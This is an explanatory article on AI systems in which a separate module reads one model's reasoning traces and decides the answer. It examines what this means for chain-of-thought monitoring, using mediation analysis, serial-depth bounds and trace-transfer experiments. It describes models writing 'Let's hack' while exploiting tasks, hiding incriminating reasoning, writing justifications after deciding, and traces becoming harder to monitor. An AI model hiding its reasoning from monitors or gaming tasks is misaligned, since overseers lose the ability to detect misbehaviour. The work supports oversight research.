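# AI systems in which a separate module reads a model's reasoning and makes the final decision

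## What does it mean for a separate module to make the final decision?

In some AI systems, one model writes out its reasoning, and a separate component uses all or part of it to decide what the system answers or does. That component may be a second language model or a simple program that counts votes. Developers build systems this way mostly because choosing among or combining several attempts at a hard problem tends to work better than making a single attempt. The arrangement complicates chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method in which a person or a program reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This method depends on the written reasoning helping to cause what the system does.

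### One model that reasons and answers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To produce a reply, software picks one token from the model's prediction, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes in this way before its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The reasoning uses repeated division. 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21.

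Older models wrote chains of thought when prompted to. Reasoning models write them by default because developers train them to with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader rewards good final answers, and training makes whatever led to those answers more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's strongest models, describes how models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes before they respond.

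On hard problems, the written reasoning helps produce the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, trace this to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A transformer is a stack of layers through which information moves only upward. A result computed near the top can return to the bottom for further processing only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Shorter reasoning can happen without being written down, and the text can leave out things that affected the answer.

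Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought and other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. The idea has some practical support, since models that exploit flaws in their tasks have written explicit statements such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Usually, one model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Let x be the question, r the chain of thought and y the answer. The model samples r from p(r | x), then y from p(y | x, r), in one continuous run. While it writes the answer, it still has the question as input, so the question can influence the answer without going through the reasoning. It also has access to the internal states it computed while writing r, which are arrays of numbers that can carry information the words do not. The answer is therefore not guaranteed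 to come from the text of the reasoning alone.

### Handing the answer to another component

In a split system, one model, the reasoner, writes the reasoning, and a separate component, the reader, decides the final answer or action. A reasoning trace is one complete chain of thought, treated as text that can be passed between components. The hand-off is whatever the reasoner passes to the reader.

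"Separate" refers to the role here and does not require a different network. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to combine several solutions to a mathematics problem, and they write the system as two steps:

- a solution model samples m candidates, yᵢ ~ p_θ(y | x);
- an aggregation model reads the problem and all the candidates and samples a final solution, ỹ ~ p_φ(ỹ | x, y₁, …, yₘ).

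The parameters θ and φ may belong to one language model or to two, and Zhao and colleagues found similar performance when a single model filled both roles. Even when the parameters are shared, the aggregation step receives the candidate solutions only as text in its prompt, without the internal states that produced them. Splitting the steps therefore lets the designer choose what the answering step can draw on, which an ordinary model leaves open.

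### How readers differ

Most of the designs can be classified by what the module receives, how many reasoning traces it reads, and whether it writes an answer or only picks one.

The reader's input matters most for oversight. If everything the reader learns from the reasoner must pass through readable text, the design has a text bottleneck, and a person can inspect the whole hand-off. Many readers also receive the original question, which gives it a direct path to the decision that bypasses the trace. A design can have both a text bottleneck and a direct path, since the bottleneck restricts only what comes from the reasoner. Some readers receive the reasoner's internal states instead of text, or in addition to it, so a person can't check the whole hand-off just by reading it.

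When the module reads many reasoning traces, it determines which of them count. A monitor may therefore flag a trace that had no effect on the outcome, or overlook the one that decided it. A module that writes its own answer can return one that no trace contains, which a module that only picks among the traces cannot do. A module that writes may also produce its own chain of thought, which gives a monitor a second text to examine, whereas one that outputs only a score leaves no such text.

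In the simplest case, the separate module is a second answering model that takes one trace, with or without the question, and writes the answer. A reward model takes a question and a candidate solution and outputs a single number for quality. Developers use reward models during training, where the scores shape the model but don't decide any particular user's answer. They also use them when the system is answering users, and software then returns the candidate with the highest score. A verifier head does a similar job inside the network, as a small output layer that turns a model's internal states into a score for a solution.

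A language-model judge reads candidates as text and names the best, sometimes with reasons. Zhao and colleagues describe one such method, universal self-consistency, which prompts a model to examine all the sampled solutions and choose the most coherent. An aggregator is any module that reads several traces and turns them into one answer, so a reward model or judge is an aggregator when it chooses among several. An action decoder, used mainly in robotics, converts a model's output into movements, often using the model's internal states together with camera images.

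| Reader | What it typically receives | Traces per decision | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answering model | Text of the trace, often the question too | One | Writes an answer |
| Reward model | Question and candidate text | Several, with a separate score for each | Picks by score |
| Verifier head | Internal states | One or several | Accepts, rejects or picks by score |
| Language-model judge | Question and candidate text | Usually several | Picks, sometimes with reasons |
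| Voting aggregator | The final answer from each trace | Several | Picks the most frequent answer |
| Writing aggregator | Question and candidate text | Several | Writes an answer |
| Action decoder | Internal states, sometimes text and sensor data | Usually one | Produces an action |

These are typical cases, and real systems mix them. For instance, a bank could have a judge narrow eight traces to two, then have a second model write the decision from those two.

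### One loan application in three designs

Suppose an applicant earns €3,000 a month and asks for a loan with repayments of €400 a month. The file also lists the applicant's postcode and two missed payments from four years ago. A reasoner reads the file and writes in its trace that repayments would take about 13 percent of income, that the missed payments are old, and that approval looks reasonable.

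In the first design, a second answering model reads that one trace and writes "approve" or "decline". If it receives only the trace, and the trace contains no hint of the postcode, the postcode cannot affect this last step, though it may still have affected what the reasoner wrote. If the bank also passes along the application file, the second model could decline because of the postcode while the trace discusses only income and missed payments. A compliance officer who read the trace would then find no problem and would not learn why the applicant was turned away.

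The second design uses a reward model. The reasoner writes eight traces, six ending in approval and two in refusal. The reward model scores each trace and gives the highest score to one that ends in refusal, so the bank declines. The officer has a complete written argument for refusal but no explanation of why it scored higher than the other seven, because the reward model produced only eight numbers.

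In the third design, an aggregator receives the same eight traces. A voting aggregator counts six approvals and two refusals and approves the loan, however good or bad the arguments are. An aggregator that writes its own answer might instead combine the points about affordability and past arrears and offer a smaller loan, which none of the traces proposed.

The reasoner's output is the same in the reward-model and aggregator versions, yet the applicant could end up with a refusal, an approval or a smaller loan. A fair amount of what such a system gets right or wrong depends on the module that reads the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect using sets of eight solutions by a small model to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Majority voting reached the right answer about 46 percent of the time, selection by a large reward model 40 percent, and their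 trained aggregator 50 percent.

### Monitors and summarisers

A chain-of-thought monitor also takes in reasoning traces and is easy to confuse with a reader, but it looks for misbehaviour and does not produce the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a system of classifiers that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. These classifiers can prevent an action, but they do not work out what the action should be.

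The boundary between a monitor and a reader is not always sharp. Korbak and colleagues note that a developer could block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. They also note that drawing a new sample can make even an error-prone monitor useful. If a system keeps drawing samples until the monitor passes one, the monitor is in effect selecting among traces, which is part of a reader's job.

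Some systems use a separate model only to summarise reasoning for display. Anthropic does not show customers the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. A different model writes a summary, which the model that did the reasoning never receives. In later turns of a conversation, Anthropic's servers restore the original reasoning from an encrypted copy. The summary therefore plays no part in producing the answer, and a customer could turn it off without changing what the system does. Because a summariser is also a separate model that reads reasoning, the test for whether a module makes the final decision has to be whether its output determines the answer.

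### Products with a separate deciding component

Companies sell systems of this kind. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the documentation for a test feature of its developer platform, describes a root agent that hands parts of a task to subagents, waits for their results and writes the final response. By default, up to three subagents work at the same time, and each can create more. They all run on the same model as the root. The "ultra" setting in ChatGPT also works this way, according to OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the feature as available for the newer GPT-6 models. SpaceXSI, the developer of the Grok models, describes a similar product in *Multi Agent*. The customer chooses between 4 and 16 agents, and a leader agent combines their discussion into one answer.

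Both developers say clearly which agent makes the final decision, but they reveal much less about the information that agent uses. SpaceXSI returns only the leader's tool calls and final response, and it encrypts the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs. OpenAI's customers can see somewhat more. They can see which agent sent a message to which, and OpenAI's sample program logs the text that subagents write. But OpenAI encrypts the messages, and it does not offer reasoning summaries while the feature is on.

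OpenAI does publish the instructions it gives these agents. According to the instructions, a subagent's final response goes straight to its parent agent. They don't describe any transfer of the subagent's chain of thought. If there is none, the root agent decides from the subagents' reports, and a monitor that reads a subagent's reasoning sees something the root agent never received. The root agent also has the user's request and the same tools as the subagents, so it can work on the question directly.

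The developer may still be able to read what encryption hides from the customer. OpenAI has added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra outside the company, which seems to include work by subagents that use tools. Outside auditors and business customers have no comparable access.

Even less is public about products presented as a single model. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes the strength of Google's Deep Think mode to reasoning that explores multiple hypotheses in parallel. Something must then turn those lines of reasoning into one reply. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the product page for a later version, lists uses and test scores but doesn't describe how the system does this.

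OpenAI's "pro" mode is similar. OpenAI tells developers that the mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer", but the sentence goes on to explain billing, so "aggregates" may describe how the work is billed as much as how the answer is produced. In its notes on GPT-5.6, OpenAI adds that pro mode does more model work and returns a single final answer. Neither description makes clear whether a vote, a reward model or another pass of the same model chooses the answer, or whether there are several complete attempts to choose from.

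OpenAI disclosed a little more about an earlier version, GPT-5 pro, which it described as the same model as GPT-5 with parallel computation at the time of use. It did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the results for the ordinary version strong proxies. That may be reasonable for many kinds of harmful output, but it does not test whatever component turns the parallel work into one answer.

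## What causal link does chain-of-thought monitoring rely on?

When the compliance officer in the loan example reads a trace to learn why the bank refused an applicant, she relies on two causal links. The trace has to reflect the reasoner's computation, and it has to influence the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar chain from a model's internal computation to its trace and then to a monitor, with a further step from reasoning to action when the model is an agent.

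Either link can fail on its own. The postcode could influence the reasoner without appearing in its trace, or it could influence the reader directly through the application file.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) divides the requirements further, into five conditions: the model must write out its reasoning and need it for complex problems; people must be able to read the text; the text must reflect the computation that took place; the monitor must catch the harm; and reading the reasoning must add something to watching actions alone. None of the five covers a separate component that takes the text and makes its own decision.

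### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

The main argument for the link from computation to text concerns steps that depend on earlier ones. In the greatest-common-divisor calculation, each division needs the remainder from the one before, so extra hardware can't do them all at once. Eight numbers, however, can be added in three rounds instead of seven, by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Between one token and the next, a transformer can do a vast amount of this parallel work but only a limited number of dependent steps.

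Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this limit into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can carry out without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They define it in three stages:

1. Describe the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one.
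2. Count the operations on the longest path from input to output, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make any function look shallow.
3. Mark the interpretable points and measure the depth between each one and the interpretable points that feed into it. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth.

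In an ordinary transformer every token counts as interpretable, so the hidden stretch is the single pass that produces one token. In each layer, attention sums over up to T tokens, which takes about log₂ T rounds of pairwise addition. The layer's other operations take on the order of log D rounds, where D is the length of the internal vectors. Over L layers, the hidden stretch therefore takes O(L(log T + log D)) rounds, where O means "grows no faster than, up to a constant factor".

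Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Upper bound for T tokens | Upper bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of its text adds 20 operations. So scaling up a transformer in the usual way fairly slowly increases the amount of serial computation it can do without writing out its reasoning. These figures count elementary arithmetic operations, and nobody knows how many of those make up one step of reasoning, so the figures are much more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether a given task needs written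 reasoning.

Changing a model's architecture affects the bound far more than changing its size. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the bound is O((L + T) log D), so it grows linearly with the length of the text. Some experimental models feed their last internal state back in as the next input and write no tokens while they reason. If people cannot interpret those states, the depth is the transformer bound multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. A memory that stores uninterpretable states between queries removes any bound in terms of L, T and D. The same calculation applies to a reasoner that passes its internal states to a reader, a case covered in a later section.

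The measure depends on judging what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't define exactly. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the computation from the text, and whether training pushed the text towards human language or something else. An interpretable token also shows only part of the computation at one point, and a low score doesn't guarantee that the tokens together explain the computation.

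### Reasoning that produces the answer and reasoning that justifies it

Korbak and colleagues distinguish a necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. The necessity comes from the limit on serial steps. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit, and the habit could fade with different training or when the model detects a monitor.

The loan decision is a shallow task because dividing €400 by €3,000 and weighing two old missed payments takes very little serial computation. A model could therefore decide to refuse the loan before it writes any reasoning. Three paragraphs about affordability would then justify the refusal without having caused it. A month-by-month forecast of the applicant's finances is much harder to do without writing out the steps, because each balance depends on the previous one. For a long enough forecast, the model would have to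 write its figures in the trace.

Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the text could omit what matters most. The model might need to write the forecast but still use the postcode to set how much risk to accept, without writing that down. Korbak and colleagues concede that on hard tasks a model may write only the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part hidden. They also concede that it is unsettled whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think planning-heavy harms such as sabotage probably do. An unfair credit decision plainly doesn't, so the architectural argument gives the compliance officer little assurance that the text would reveal one.

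### What the trace and the output must share

A monitor can learn something about an output from a trace only if the two vary together. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this exact. They write X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The conditional mutual information

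I(Z;O|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

is the amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Here H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a system approves one particular application in half of its runs, the uncertainty is one bit. Traces that always reveal the decision share one bit with it, and traces that look the same before approvals and refusals share none.

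Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading the trace as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)) and I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

The second equation splits the information the trace gives about the output into a part about the property and a part about everything else. If I(Z;O|X) is zero, both parts are zero and the monitor gains nothing from the trace. A positive value is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because all the shared information could be in the second part. For example, a monitor might be able to predict a program's structure and variable names perfectly from the trace but learn nothing about whether the program cheats.

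Real monitors also fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An information gap arises when the monitor can't work out from the trace what the model will do, for example because the trace is in a code. Elicitation error arises when the monitor could foresee the output but misjudges whether it has the property being monitored for. They expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which have limited ability to hide messages in ordinary text.

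A positive value doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the answer, either. Anwar and colleagues point out that the condition also holds when the trace is an after-the-fact explanation or contains excerpts of the output. The value can also be zero when the model needed the reasoning. If a model answers 21 on every run of the divisor problem, there is no uncertainty for the trace to reduce, even if the model could never have reached 21 without writing the steps.

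Developers can still train for this quantity. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its output is more probable given its own trace than it is on average across 16 traces for the same prompt. In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) applied this reward to three models whose traces had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three.

### Tests that change the reasoning

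Testing whether the text affects the answer requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, set the pattern for these tests in 2023, using models that are now far out of date. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, since an unchanged answer suggests that the missing steps were unnecessary. They inserted mistakes to see whether the answer would follow them. They also paraphrased the reasoning. A changed answer in that test would be worrying, because it would mean the exact wording carried information that its ordinary meaning did not. How much the models relied on their text varied greatly between tasks.

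Suppose someone changes the first remainder in the divisor problem from 147 to 157. A model that follows the altered text will answer 1. A model that still answers 21 may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and spotted the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore sorts the results of inserted errors into error propagation, bypass and self-correction. A test that checks only whether the answer changed would count self-correction as bypass and understate how much the model used its reasoning. The paper also reports an attempt to shift cases from one type to another by adding a direction to the model's internal states, but error rates stayed flat at every strength.

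Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, changed the internal states and left the words alone. They ran a model on a question with reasoning and again without it. Then they copied states from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens and recorded the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer, Δ_cot. Doing the same at random other positions gave a control drop, Δ_ctrl. Leaving aside some safeguards against tiny numbers, their mediation index for a layer is

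(Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl),

with zero in place of any negative value. Drops of 3 and 1, for instance, give an index of 0.5. They call one minus the index "bypass".

On 20 school mathematics problems, the index ranged from 0 to 0.868, with five problems scoring zero. It tended to be higher on problems that took more arithmetic steps. It was near zero on all ten questions about common misconceptions. On a third set of questions, a small model tuned for reasoning averaged 0.082, while a related model nearly four times its size averaged 0.0065.

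These numbers are weak evidence. The models were small, and DialoGPT-large, which worked the mathematics problems, is an old dialogue model. It received solutions from the dataset, so the test didn't measure its use of its own reasoning. The prompt template for the misconception questions included the cue "Let's think step by step" but no steps, so a result near zero is unsurprising. A low value at one layer may also mean only that the model had already read the text at an earlier layer, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge.

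High values are ambiguous too, because a token's hidden state can hold information that its text does not. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) transplanted the hidden states of individual reasoning tokens into a run where the model answered directly. Some of these transplants led to the right answer even when the written reasoning was wrong. An experiment on hidden states can therefore show that the reasoning positions matter without showing that the text at those positions does.

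Better evidence comes from large reasoning models writing their own traces. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partly finished traces in three ways. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states. They also stopped the model early and forced it to answer, and they asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

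On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of mostly recall questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate early in the trace, long before the text revealed the answer. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text monitor gained accuracy over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The text therefore kept pace with the model's internal answer on the hard questions but lagged behind it on the easy ones. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and still 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so question difficulty alone did not eliminate it.

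Probes show that the answer is present in the model's internal states, but this doesn't show that the rest of the trace has no effect. The model may have a strong first guess and then genuinely check it. But stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy, so most of the text on the easy questions was not needed for the answer. Signs of doubt in the text were more trustworthy, since backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift.

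### How monitorable frontier models are now

Most of these experiments used models well behind the frontier, and in frontier models the link from computation to text has recently weakened. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models could do little to shape their reasoning on request, and described this as reassuring for monitoring. Six months later, the company's system card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted by Davies and Bearman. It also says the set of tasks the model can do without any chain of thought is "greatly expanded".

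*Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical review of the system card, reproduces figures showing that in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how long a mathematics task GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The review gives the result as about 30 minutes and says the model's general ability would suggest five to nine. The institute warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

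Other developers report a milder version of the same trend. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative, according to Davies and Bearman, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. These reports can't be compared exactly because each company mostly runs its own private tests. No developer reports on all five of Davies and Bearman's conditions, though each condition has been covered by at least one developer.

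*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models that predict text better before further training can also do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and ability without written reasoning.

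Astra's architecture may also have contributed to the decline. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before writing a token and so has greater opaque serial depth than its layer count suggests. OpenAI maintains that this did not cause the decline, while *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the decline is too large for general ability alone to explain.

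The traces still have some use. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a common score for monitors, which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that catches 90 percent of the bad cases and passes 80 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72. Monitors that see only the reasoning do worse on Astra than on earlier models, but OpenAI's deployed monitor also sees actions and tool results, and monitors that see only actions reportedly do better on Astra than on earlier models.

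In a split system, a reasoner that can solve more of a problem without writing out the steps can leave more out of its trace. If the reader also receives the question, the same ability makes it need the trace less, because it can solve more of the problem itself.

### The causal diagram for a split system

With two components, the routes from the question to the decision look like this:

```
question ---> reasoner's internals ---> trace ---> reader ---> decision
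   |                   |                             ^
   |                   +...... internal states ......+
   +------------------ direct path ------------------+
```

The dotted route exists only in designs that pass on internal states. A monitor that reads the trace can't detect influence through that route or the direct path.

If the designer removes both, the reader receives no information about the case except the trace, so the link from text to decision holds for that case by construction. Removing them does not strengthen the link from the reasoner's internals to the trace.

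Findings about how much a single model's answer depends on its reasoning trace don't automatically apply when a second model reads the trace and makes the final decision. On an easy question, DeepSeek-R1 may reach its answer before it starts to write, so the trace has little effect on that answer. But a second model that sees only the trace depends on it entirely. In other cases, the first model may need every line of its reasoning, while a second model that also sees the question may use none of it.

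Mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect between the routes it takes, can measure this. Suppose the bank's file contains a note that the branch manager would like to see the loan approved. Call the prompt with the note biased and the prompt without it original. The reasoner writes many traces under each prompt, and the reader decides with different combinations of prompt and trace. The approval rates in this invented example are:

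| | Trace written under the original prompt | Trace written under the biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reader receives the original prompt | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Reader receives the biased prompt | not measured | 0.8 |

The note raises approval from 0.2 to 0.8, a total effect of 0.6. Replacing only the trace raises approval from 0.2 to 0.7, so 0.5 of the effect passes through the trace. Giving the reader the biased prompt as well adds the remaining 0.1, which is the note's direct effect. About five sixths of the note's influence therefore passes through the trace, which a monitor can read.

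That split depends on the order of the swaps. *MediPFN* (2026), a paper on statistical mediation, uses the opposite order and changes the prompt first. With A(p, t) as the approval rate for prompt p and trace t, and with 0 for original and 1 for biased, its formula is

A(1,1) − A(0,0) = [A(1,1) − A(1,0)] + [A(1,0) − A(0,0)],

where the first bracket is the effect through the trace and the second is the direct effect. This needs the empty cell of the table, A(1,0). If that rate were 0.3, the answer would again be 0.5 and 0.1. If it were 0.5, each route would account for 0.3. The note would then have a large direct effect on a reader with a neutral trace and a small one on a reader whose trace already argued for approval. An auditor should therefore fill in all four cells.

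In medicine, nobody can give a patient a treatment while holding the body's response at what it would have been without treatment, so statisticians rely on assumptions to estimate the outcome in that case. In a split system with a text hand-off, an experimenter can paste in the trace from the other condition. Experiments that pass one model's trace to another, covered in the next section, do essentially this.

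An input can have a large effect on a model's answer through the reasoning text without the text revealing that input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports a mediation test on models whose prompts contained hints to the answer. Even when the trace never mentioned the hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero, while some of the direct effects were not distinguishable from zero. The hint had therefore changed the answer by changing the reasoning. In the loan example, the compliance officer could read the argument that won the approval and find nothing about the manager's note. She would have to compare that trace with traces from runs without the note to see what the note had done.

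## If a second model answers from the reasoning, does the reasoning determine the answer?

A reasoning trace passed to a second model usually has a large effect on that model's answer. But the effect can come from a single line that states the result, and on some questions the second model would give the same answer without the trace. Researchers can tell these cases apart by cutting the trace short, deleting its conclusion, swapping it for another model's trace or withholding the question from the second model.

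### Handing over a trace one tenth at a time

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning traces from three open models to four weaker ones, for twelve pairs of reasoner and reader. The questions came from AIME, MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions that mostly test knowledge) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles whose answer is a table of matching facts).

The researchers split each trace into ten consecutive segments of roughly equal length. The reader saw the question with no trace, then with the first segment, then with the first two, and so on up to the full trace. In one mode, they marked the partial trace as finished, so the reader had to answer at once. In the other, they left it open, so the reader could continue the reasoning before answering.

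When given complete traces, the readers were almost as accurate as the reasoners. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. One reader, SmolLM3-3B, solves only about 10 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles with its own reasoning, while the three reasoners solve 80 to 96 percent. SmolLM3-3B must therefore have got most of its correct answers from the traces.

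To find out what the readers were using, Cheng and colleagues took the runs where the reasoner was right and the reader answered correctly from at least one partial trace. For each run, they found the shortest partial trace that led the reader to a correct answer and checked whether it already contained the full answer.

| Questions | First correct before the answer appeared, forced to answer | First correct before the answer appeared, free to continue |
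|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | — |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5 percent of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. The four readers also improved almost in step, although their own accuracy on AIME ranges from 16 to 46 percent. Both results suggest the readers were mostly copying the answer from the trace.

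Once the readers could continue the reasoning, they usually succeeded before the answer appeared in it. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort 494 of the partial traces that had enabled a failing reader to succeed without revealing the answer. In 235, the useful part was an approach, such as an equation or a way of dividing the problem into cases, and in 234 it was concrete progress, such as a partial calculation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with the model on 42 of the 50 cases they checked, so the even split is approximate.

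On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the readers already differed in accuracy with no trace, and they kept roughly the same ranking through much of the trace. Nearly two thirds of their first correct forced answers came before the trace gave the answer, which suggests the readers were using knowledge they already had.

I would not lean too hard on the exact percentages.

Some early successes on MMLU-Pro are luck, because a random guess among ten options is right one time in ten and each longer partial trace gives the reader another chance. The AIME figure may instead understate early successes. The check for the answer looked for the number anywhere in the trace, and a number such as 12 can appear in an intermediate step long before the trace gives it as the result.

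On ZebraLogic, readers used partial answers. By the time they first got the whole table right, they had seen an average of 82.8 percent of its entries when they had to answer at once, but only 37.7 percent when they could continue.

### Traces that pull a reader off course

Cheng and colleagues' readers were weaker than their reasoners, so following the trace was usually a good idea. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave each model's traces to every other model in a set of five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They first had another model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that stated the answer and leave the rest unchanged.

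On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a clinical value based on a patient's notes, agreement between models rose from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent when they answered from the same reasoning trace. Sometimes they agreed on the same wrong answer. Agreement rose less, from 54 to 62 percent, when the task was to infer an instruction from examples, which involves less calculation.

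The accuracy figures on MedCalc-Bench are more informative because they include stronger readers paired with weaker traces. The stated answers were deleted from all traces in this table.

| Reader | No trace | Its own trace | Trace from the 1.5B model | Trace from GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10% | 14% | 14% | 26% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 24% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 43% | 24% | 43% |
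| QwQ-32B | 36% | 38% | 30% | 40% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 41% | 34% | 44% |

GPT-OSS-20B answered 45 percent of the questions correctly with no reasoning and 24 percent with the smallest model's trace. Its input included the patient's notes both times. A reader model that sees the question directly may therefore still fail to overrule a bad trace.

Deleting the sentences that state an answer doesn't necessarily delete the last calculation before it, so some readers may have needed only one more step. How much the deletion matters seems to depend on the reader. With GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the smallest model scored 39 percent with the stated answers and 26 percent without them. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 39 percent with them and 44 percent without, a difference that could easily be noise with 100 questions.

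Agreement among readers is weak evidence that a trace is sound. Pal and colleagues trained one small model further with reinforcement learning and passed its traces to the five readers. Agreement rose from 11 to 39 percent, but accuracy stayed at about 30 percent. In a survey, 15 researchers in computer science and healthcare also tended to prefer the kinds of trace that produced more agreement. The survey covered only four kinds, but it raises the possibility that the traces most persuasive to models also convince human monitors most, whether or not the traces are right.

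### Copying, building and already knowing

These experiments distinguish whether a reader copies a conclusion stated in the trace, builds on partial reasoning, or answers from its own knowledge. Suppose the bank's reasoner writes a month-by-month forecast of the applicant's finances and ends with "decline".

A reader that copies the conclusion uses only the last word, "decline". The forecast matters only if it led the reasoner to write that word, which is the question about single models from the previous section. If a monitor catches a mistake in the forecast, that mistake would not affect this reader's decision as long as the conclusion stayed the same. To detect copying, an auditor can delete the conclusion and see whether the decision changes.

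If the reader builds on the forecast, the monthly balances matter, and an error or slant in them can carry over into the decision. This is the most favorable case for a monitor, but the trace no longer contains the whole argument. For example, the reader may take a forecast that stops in June and work out the rest itself. The monitor should also read those steps if the reader writes them down. Otherwise, it can't see part of the reasoning.

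If the second model's answer doesn't depend on the reasoning it reads, the reasoning is a poor guide to the decision. The decision can be harmful even when the reasoning looks harmless, and alarming reasoning may have had no influence on it. An auditor can test for this by removing the reasoning, or replacing it with reasoning for the opposite decision, and checking whether the answer changes.

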